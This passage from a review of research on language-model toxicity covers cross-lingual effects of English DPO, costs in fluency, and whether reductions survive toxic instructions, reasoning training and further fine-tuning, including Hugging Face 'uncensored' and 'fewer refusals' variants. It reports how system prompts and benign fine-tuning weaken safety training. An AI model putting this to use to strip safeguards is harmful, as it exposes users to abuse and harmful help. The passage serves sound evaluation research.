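That supports their explanation, but model size may also matter. Wang, Ping and colleagues found that larger models were harder to detoxify with further training on clean text. Training all the parameters of BLOOM 7.1B would help separate the two causes.

The results contrast with earlier work on malicious instructions. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which preference tuning in English gave only limited protection against harmful requests in other languages. Perhaps a model can avoid abusive words in Hindi without recognising a dangerous request in that language. In Friedrich and colleagues' M-ALERT results, the same model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another, which also suggests that a model that is civil in a language may still be unsafe in it.

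### Why English training affects other languages

Li and colleagues' explanation builds on Lee and colleagues' study of GPT-2, in which DPO made toxic neurons less active. If a French insult and its English equivalent produce similar vectors inside the model, they will activate the same neurons. A change that makes those neurons less active after English insults will then also make them less active after French ones.

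To look for such neurons in mGPT, the researchers used the same kind of English toxicity probe as Lee and colleagues. They picked the 100 of the model's 196,608 feed-forward neurons that were most likely to promote toxic words, then kept the 36 that were active while the model continued toxic English prompts.

Several of the 36 neurons promoted related words in many languages. One, for example, promoted words for sex and pornography in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages. Lowering the activations of all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four of them made the model continue "I want to" and its Chinese, French and Spanish equivalents with obscene text. After DPO, the average activation of the 36 neurons was lower in every language.

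The experiment shows that a few neurons can affect toxicity in many languages at once. It is weaker evidence that DPO works mainly through those neurons. Li and colleagues could not identify a toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36 neurons, and Yang and colleagues later found that suppressing toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of DPO's effect in the four models they studied. If DPO instead works through many small shifts across the network, shared representations could still allow its effect to carry over to French.

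Li and colleagues also tested whether English training helps more in languages that the model represents similarly to English. They took 200 toxic prompts in both English and another language, and used mGPT's internal vectors to match each non-English prompt to its English version. The share of correct matches, averaged over layers, is the language's retrieval accuracy. Across languages, the correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in EMT was 0.73 for mGPT, and between 0.59 and 0.78 for the two BLOOM models and Llama 2.

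EMT fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, which also had the highest retrieval accuracy. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. The amount of text may therefore matter more than a language's relationship to English. Czech is distantly related to English and uses the Latin alphabet, yet it did little better than Korean.

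Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a similar experiment on newer models, and their results also suggest that the amount of text available in a language matters more. They trained four tuned models and the available base versions on the same English pairs. The similarity of sentence representations predicted the fall in toxicity for Gemma 2 9B, but the relationship was reversed in Aya Expanse, another multilingual model. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was a more consistent predictor. Except in the Aya models, toxicity fell more in languages with a larger share, with moderate correlations (0.4 to 0.6). Similarity to English in grammar, language family or geography did not reliably predict the fall in toxicity.

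Common Crawl only approximates the models' actual training data, which most developers do not describe in enough detail. The two studies' results also differ for Dutch, which improved greatly in Li and colleagues' test of mGPT but relatively little in the newer models, so a rule based on one model may not hold for others.

### Examples of good text are not enough

Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning in English. They fine-tuned on two sets of harmless text. The first was about 95,000 comments from news sites that few human raters had found toxic. The second was the preferred half of the DPO pairs, so that they could compare the two methods on the same good examples. The table shows EMT outside English before and after each kind of further training.

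| Tuned model | Before | After civil comments | After preferred texts only | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

Supervised fine-tuning on either set made all four models more toxic, but DPO made them all less toxic. DPO lowered EMT by 37 to 41 per cent in three models but by only 11 per cent in Gemma 2. The models in the last two columns were trained on the same preferred texts, so most of DPO's benefit must come from the contrast with the rejected texts or from the DPO method.

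This result is compatible with the large effect of instruction tuning in earlier experiments. Both sets of harmless text contain ordinary comments or continuations but no examples of an assistant answering a request. Training on them may have made the models behave more like base models, which copy the tone of a hostile prompt.

DPO had a recognisable effect on style. Models trained with it often treated a hostile prompt as a quotation in a news story. One of the researchers and an outside annotator noticed this when they read the continuations of the prompts that had led to each model's 100 most and least toxic texts. After a string of insults, for instance, Aya Expanse explained that they were a message from a Canadian family. Li and colleagues give examples in English and Spanish in which mGPT did the same, closing the quotation and attributing it to a speaker.

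This improves the continuation, since the models stop adding abuse of their own. But it also suggests that they learned one habit that works well on half-finished sentences. That habit may not help much in a conversation, where the user's message is already complete.

### Costs in fluency and variety

A model that becomes less toxic in another language may also write worse in it. Li and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a second model, in this case mT5-XL. For a continuation of T tokens after prompt p, it is:

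PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log q(xₜ | p, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here q is the probability that the second model assigns to each token. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. Perplexity rose in all six models, by between 13 per cent in BLOOM 7.1B and 37 per cent in BLOOM 1.7B. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity more.

Some of this comes from the change in tone rather than a loss of fluency. After a sentence full of insults, another insult is more predictable than a calm remark, so a model that changes its tone will score worse even if its grammar is perfect. Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring perplexity on continuations of neutral sentences. They still found that both Aya models became less fluent after DPO, so at least some of the loss of fluency is real.

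The two studies measured variety differently and got opposite results. Li and colleagues counted the distinct words and short phrases among a model's continuations, and found fewer of them after DPO in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya-23. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted the distinct words that had not appeared in the prompt, and found more of them. These findings can both be true, because a model can repeat less of the prompt while its continuations become more alike.

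The most visible side effect is that a model may switch languages. In one of Neplenbroek and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 Instruct gave a toxic German continuation of a German prompt. After DPO in English, the continuation was not toxic, but it was no longer in German. Llama 3.1 stayed in the right language less often after this training. The two Aya models did not have this problem, yet their toxicity still fell by about 40 per cent, so switching languages can't explain the whole reduction in toxicity.

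General ability changed less. Li and colleagues tested BLOOM 7.1B on three sets of multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, and no score moved by more than 0.7 points. But on one of the three sets, the model answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly even before DPO, and guessing would give 25 per cent. A score that close to chance might not fall much even if the model had lost knowledge.

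### Human and AI feedback

The source of the preference judgements may also affect how well tuning carries over. Jain and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 7B, both tuned on preferences in English. Google used human preferences for one, and Hugging Face used preferences from an AI model for the other, Zephyr 7B Gemma. The version tuned on AI preferences was less toxic in English, while the version tuned on human preferences was less toxic in other languages.

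On average, the difference between human and AI feedback is small. AT was 0.133 with human feedback and 0.136 with AI feedback on both high-resource and medium-resource prompts. EP was slightly lower with AI feedback in both groups (17.2 against 17.6 per cent on high-resource prompts, and 14.0 against 16.8 per cent on medium-resource prompts).

Jain and colleagues suggest that an AI judge's assessments of toxicity may match Perspective's more closely than people's do. This could explain an advantage in English, but not why it reverses in other languages. They also note that Hugging Face used DPO, which earlier research had linked to a loss of multilingual ability. A fairer test would collect judgments from people and an AI model on the same pairs of answers, then use each set to train a separate copy of one base model with the same method.

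### Languages without a toxicity classifier

All three studies of multilingual toxicity relied on Perspective, so they cover the same 17 languages. None of these is among the world's least documented languages, and Jain and colleagues say a lack of detection tools kept them from covering more languages.

RTP-LX provides prompts in about ten more languages, including Thai, Hebrew and Danish, but researchers still need a way to score the continuations. A list of toxic words would miss too much. When De Wynter and colleagues tried one on their toxic prompts, it flagged only 24 per cent on average, ranging from 10 per cent in Japanese to 46 per cent in Thai.

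Chat models are an imperfect substitute too. De Wynter and colleagues asked ten models to label the prompts and compared their labels with human annotators' labels. The models usually detected violence, sexual content and insults but often missed bias and microaggressions, which are subtle slights against a group. A chat model used as a judge could therefore miss the kind of hostility most likely to remain after tuning.

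Native speakers could score the continuations instead. RTP-LX has about 1,100 prompts per language, so with one continuation each from the base and tuned versions of a model, they would read about 2,200 short texts per language. If tuning lowered the toxicity rate from 20 to 15 per cent, a sample of this size would have a more than 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

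## Does the reduction survive toxic instructions and further fine-tuning?

The reduction in toxicity can disappear when someone asks a tuned model for toxic text or trains it further. InstructGPT, an early tuned model from OpenAI, was more toxic than its base model when instructed to be toxic. In a later experiment, a single pass through harmless training data raised the toxicity rates of five of six chat models, in some cases to about the level of a base model. But a few models hardly changed under toxic instructions or further training.

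### InstructGPT under three instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made InstructGPT from GPT-3 at three sizes. They first trained GPT-3 on example answers that about 40 contractors had written, many in response to requests from OpenAI's customers. They then trained it further with RLHF, using the contractors' rankings of different answers to the same request. During this stage they mixed in some of GPT-3's pretraining text, because the model otherwise got worse at several ordinary language tasks.

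To measure toxicity, they drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread about evenly from harmless to very toxic. The models continued these prompts with an instruction to be respectful, with no such instruction, and with an instruction to be toxic or biased. The table shows average Perspective scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Told to be respectful | No instruction | Told to be toxic |
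|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| After example answers only | 0.199 | 0.211 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. Its average toxicity score was 16 per cent lower than GPT-3's when both were told to be respectful, and 40 per cent higher when both were told to be toxic. OpenAI's claim of about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs applies only to the respectful condition.

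The contractors also rated the continuations of 1,729 prompts, with and without the instruction to be respectful. Like Perspective's scores, their ratings showed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the instruction and about as toxic without it.

The gap in toxicity scores between the respectful and toxic conditions was about four times as wide for InstructGPT (0.204) as for GPT-3 (0.052). Tuning had therefore made the model more responsive to both kinds of instruction, but not more civil in general. Under the toxic instruction, the smallest InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters) scored 0.263, barely above the 0.250 for GPT-3 of the same size. The difference was largest at 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 scored 0.261. When told to be toxic, the InstructGPT models wrote very toxic text even after mild prompts.

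Telling the model to be respectful didn't remove bias either. Ouyang and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one sentence over the other in CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences for detecting social bias. A score of 1 means no preference and 0 means complete certainty. With that instruction, InstructGPT's score fell from 0.413 to 0.243, so its preferences became stronger, although not always in favour of the stereotype.

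### Why obedience can raise toxicity

A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. The instruction may make toxic words more likely, but the model has not been specially trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT was rewarded during training for following them. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who judged training answers to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful. The contractors prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

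The researchers made this choice knowingly. Whether a text does harm depends on how it is used, and someone might want toxic sentences to train a better toxicity classifier. They left it to later work to train the model to refuse some requests.

The effect also follows from the mathematics of the reinforcement learning stage. Leaving out the part that concerns pretraining text, the training maximises the average of:

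r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model as it was after the example answers. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The best possible π gives each answer a probability proportional to:

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If a toxic answer has a reward Δ higher than a civil one, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the toxic answer relative to the civil one by exp(Δ/β).

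Suppose a model would write something toxic 25 per cent of the time before this stage. If a user requests toxic text and the toxic answer earns an extra reward equal to β, its probability rises to 48 per cent. If the user requests respectful text and the toxic answer earns β less, its probability falls to 11 per cent. The same reward model can produce both results if it scores answers higher for complying with the request, even if it doesn't reward toxicity itself.

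The scores in the table fit this account. After training on example answers alone, the model was less toxic than GPT-3 in all three conditions, and the sharp rise under the toxic instruction appeared only after reinforcement learning. The pretraining text did not cause the rise, because a version trained without it scored 0.427. However, the contractors liked the model trained only on example answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text. That may partly explain its low toxicity.

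### Toxic instructions and newer models

Kini, Reddy and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026). They asked each model to continue 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, writing about 150 words for each. A system prompt, a general instruction of the kind companies use to set a chatbot's behaviour, preceded each request. Some system prompts were neutral, some encouraged toxic text and some forbade it. The table gives average Perspective scores out of 100 for the five ordinary instruct models.

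| Instruct model | Toxicity forbidden | Neutral | Toxicity encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.0 | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.5 | 11.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.0 | 27.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 32.6 | 57.4 |

Encouraging toxicity roughly doubled the toxicity scores of the four Qwen models but made no difference to Llama 3.1's. A developer can therefore train a model to follow requests in general without making it follow requests to be toxic. The scores don't show whether Llama 3.1 refused the prompts or continued them civilly. The study reports no toxicity scores for base models, so it can't show whether the Qwen models became more toxic than their base versions, as InstructGPT did.

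### Training a model to reason

Kini and colleagues mainly study a newer kind of further training, which produces reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and programming. The study covers three ways of making them: supervised fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger reasoning model. The researchers scored only the final answers.

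Kini and colleagues compare each method's average with the average of all five instruct models. This comparison is misleading because each method covers different models, and the instruct models vary widely. The table below instead compares each group of reasoning models with its own instruct counterparts, using the published scores for individual models.

| Method | Toxicity forbidden | Neutral | Toxicity encouraged |
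|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (3 models) | 18.7 → 40.9 | 24.0 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (3 models) | 6.8 → 20.9 | 9.7 → 31.4 | 22.7 → 44.9 |
| Distillation (4 models) | 15.6 → 13.8 | 20.0 → 20.3 | 37.7 → 45.1 |

The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning raised toxicity most and that reinforcement learning had a milder effect. In the matched comparison, however, toxicity under neutral system prompts rose more with reinforcement learning (21.7 points) than with supervised fine-tuning (18.0). Distillation made almost no difference on average, but individual models changed a lot in both directions. Under neutral prompts, the distilled Qwen 7B was half as toxic as its instruct counterpart. The distilled Llama 8B scored 50.1 when encouraged to be toxic, so it showed none of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's resistance.

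The system prompt also had much less effect on the models made by supervised fine-tuning. At 1.5 billion parameters, the reasoning model scored 41.3 when told to avoid toxic text and 43.3 when encouraged to write it, a gap of 2 points, compared with 17 for its instruct counterpart. The gap fell from 30 points to 7 at 7 billion parameters, and from 40 to 16 at 14 billion. This weaker response made the models more toxic when the instruction was civil, but it also limited the effect of a toxic instruction.

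The smallest of these models may have a technical fault. Kini and colleagues report that it refused all of a set of simple moral questions, but none when the questions followed five worked examples. A cautious model would be unlikely to change so completely, so this one may have failed to produce an answer in the expected form. If it also repeated parts of the toxic prompts instead of properly continuing them, Perspective would give it a high score whatever the system prompt was. Reading a few dozen of its outputs would show whether it has this fault.

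The model pairings are also uncertain. A reasoning model can lose the benefit of instruct tuning only if its developers started from an instruct model, and the study doesn't document this for each pair. DeepScaleR, one of the models in the reinforcement learning group, has almost the same toxicity scores as the distilled Qwen model of the same size (23.6 and 23.3 under neutral prompts). If its developers started from that distilled model, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to its toxicity. Judging by their names, the two Qwen3 reasoning models were probably built from the same base model as the instruct model, rather than from the instruct model itself.

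Kini and colleagues connect the rise in toxicity with drift, the distance between a reasoning model's output and that of its instruct counterpart. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and at 1.5 billion parameters the most toxic model had also drifted furthest. But the measure covers both the intermediate steps and the answer:

KL(steps and answer) = KL(steps) + average KL(answer, given the steps)

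Intermediate steps are long, and small differences at each token add up. A model could therefore drift a long way just by starting to write out its reasoning, even if its answers were no more toxic than before. Drift is a useful warning that behaviour may have changed, but it can't show that the change is for the worse.

### Harmless data and harmful requests

Many companies and hobbyists train chat models further for their own purposes, such as customer support or better German. The best-known early warning about this is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In part of the study, they trained two chat models on popular instruction datasets not meant to cause harm. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst rating.

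| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% |

All five rates rose after one epoch (one pass through the data). Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse, but more epochs did not necessarily do so. The rises show that the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, not that their continuations became more toxic. Safety weakened most consistently on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, where an answer can be harmful without containing rude language.

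### One pass through Dolly

Hawkins and colleagues asked the same question about toxicity. In their second experiment, they trained six chat models for one epoch on Dolly, which contains about 15,000 ordinary requests and answers. They trained with LoRA on a modest graphics processor available through Google Colab. They repeated their toxicity test afterward with the same 2,400 prompts.

The last column shows how much of the developer's original reduction the new training undid. A figure of 100 per cent would mean that toxicity had returned to the base model's rate.

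| Model | Base | Developer's chat version | After Dolly | Reduction undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 86% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 197% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% | – |

The toxicity rate rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in every model except Llama 2. Gemma-2B's rate rose the most and ended well above that of its base version. Most of the new toxic text came after prompts that already contained severe abuse. On those prompts, Gemma-2B's rate rose from 1.5 to 14.6 per cent, compared with a rise from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent on random prompts. The two Phi models' rates rose by less than one percentage point on random prompts.

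Llama 2's rate of toxic continuations fell too little to matter, whichever figure is correct. The paper reports a fall of 0.1 percentage points in its text, but the rates in its table differ by 0.5 points. The results for the separate groups of prompts imply 150 toxic continuations before the training and 140 after it, a fall of 0.4 points, so the figure in the text appears to be a mistake.

Llama 2's stability contrasts with Qi and colleagues' finding that the same chat model became much more willing to answer harmful requests after training on the same dataset. Refusals may be easier to lose than civil language. But Qi and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, while Hawkins and colleagues trained only a small added set, which may have done less damage. Running both tests on one retrained model would show whether fine-tuning can weaken refusals without making the model's language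 more toxic.

The models can't have learned to be abusive directly from the training data, since Dolly isn't meant to contain toxic text. The speed of the change fits the evidence that preference tuning bypasses a model's toxic directions instead of removing them, so a small adjustment could reactivate them.

### Forgetting or learning?

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations but leave testing them to future work. Further fine-tuning might erase the developer's safety training, in which case a model's toxicity should return towards the rate of its own base version. Or the model might learn the patterns of the new data, in which case all models trained on Dolly should end up at a similar rate. The paper's published figures allow a rough test of both explanations.

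Forgetting could explain the results for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which went back almost to their base rates, but not for the other two pairs. Gemma-2B had the lowest base rate, 5.0 per cent, and should have stopped near it. Instead, it reached 8.8 per cent after fine-tuning on Dolly, the highest rate of the four models, and the gap is about five times its standard error. Llama 2 should have risen towards its base rate of 9.2 per cent, the highest of the four, but it stayed near 6 per cent, which was the lowest rate after Dolly.

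A common rate fits the models' final rates better than each model's own base rate does. Before the Dolly training, the highest of the six rates was about ten times the lowest, and afterwards it was one and a half times the lowest. For the four models with a public base version, predicting the final rate from the model's own base rate gives an average error of 2.1 percentage points, while predicting it from the average final rate of the other five Dolly-trained models gives an error of 1.3 points.

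However, if the six models had the same true rate, differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Most of the discrepancy comes from Gemma-2B. The other five rates are compatible with a single value of about 6.4 per cent (p = 0.29, chi-squared test). This calculation treats the models' continuations as independent, although all six models received the same prompts.

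The evidence for a common rate is still modest, because the two explanations lead to similar predictions here. The four models' base rates average 7.2 per cent and their rates after Dolly average 7.0 per cent, so forgetting looks almost complete on average, but not when the models are checked separately. Both processes could also be at work, with the new data weakening the old training while setting a new style.

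Results for base models give some further support to the learning explanation. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, training on Dolly made the base Llama 1 models somewhat less toxic. The same data may therefore make a very toxic model less toxic and a very civil one more toxic. That study used a different test, so its rates can't be compared directly with these.

The experiment may not separate the effect of Dolly training from that of compression. The names of five of the six Dolly-trained models include "4bit", which indicates that the researchers compressed the weights to save memory. Compression might raise toxicity by itself, and the study has no compressed model without the Dolly training for comparison. The sixth model, Phi-3.5, has no such label, but its rate still rose from 3.9 to 6.4 per cent, so compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

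### Models that other people have tuned

In their third experiment, Hawkins and colleagues tested chat models that members of the public had trained further and shared on the website Hugging Face. They chose two popular variants of each of the six chat models. People had downloaded these variants more than 60,000 times in total in the previous month.

| Chat model | Original rate | First variant | Second variant |
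|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | "Uncensored": 10.0% | Guanaco data: 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | German: 4.0% | Chinese: 5.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | Customer support: 2.4% | Orca data: 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | Fewer refusals: 0.8% | EZO: 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | Moxoff: 10.0% | Alpaca-style: 3.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | Italian: 4.8% | Japanese: 3.6% |

Further training raised the toxicity rate in eight of the twelve variants and lowered it in four, by 0.3 points or less in each case. Half of the variants stayed within half a point of the original chat models. The purpose of the training was a poor predictor of its effect on toxicity. On the prompts with severe abuse, Llama 3.1's rate of 7.2 per cent fell to 5.7 in the German version and rose to 10.2 in the Chinese version.

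The Gemma 2 variant with fewer refusals had only a slightly higher toxicity rate than the original, 0.8 per cent compared with 0.6. If the modification worked as intended, the original model's low toxicity can't have depended mainly on refusing. It is also possible that the original rarely refused to continue half-sentences, so the modification had little to change in this test.

These variants also offer some evidence on whether forgetting or learning explains the change in toxicity. If forgetting were the only cause, any harmless dataset should eventually return a model to the same base rate. Gemma-2B instead reached 2.4 per cent after customer-support training, 6.7 per cent after the Orca data and 8.8 per cent after Dolly, against a base rate of 5.0 per cent. This suggests that the content of the data matters. But Hawkins and colleagues did not know exactly what data or settings the variants'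 creators had used, and some may have trained for much longer than others. A proper test would train copies of one chat model on several harmless datasets for the same number of steps and measure toxicity along the way.

None of the twelve variants came with published safety test results, so people who downloaded them had no way of knowing which had become more toxic. The developer's figures for the original model would have misled them in several cases, most of all for Phi-3-mini, where one popular variant was nearly three times as toxic as the original.

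Mixing safe answers into the new training data can limit the damage. Qi and colleagues tried this with the safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had written for Llama 1. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone had raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. With 250 safety examples added, the rate rose to 21.8 per cent, and with 500 it rose to 19.7. Adding 1,000 brought no further improvement (22.1 per cent), and with every mixture the rate was still more than three times its original level.
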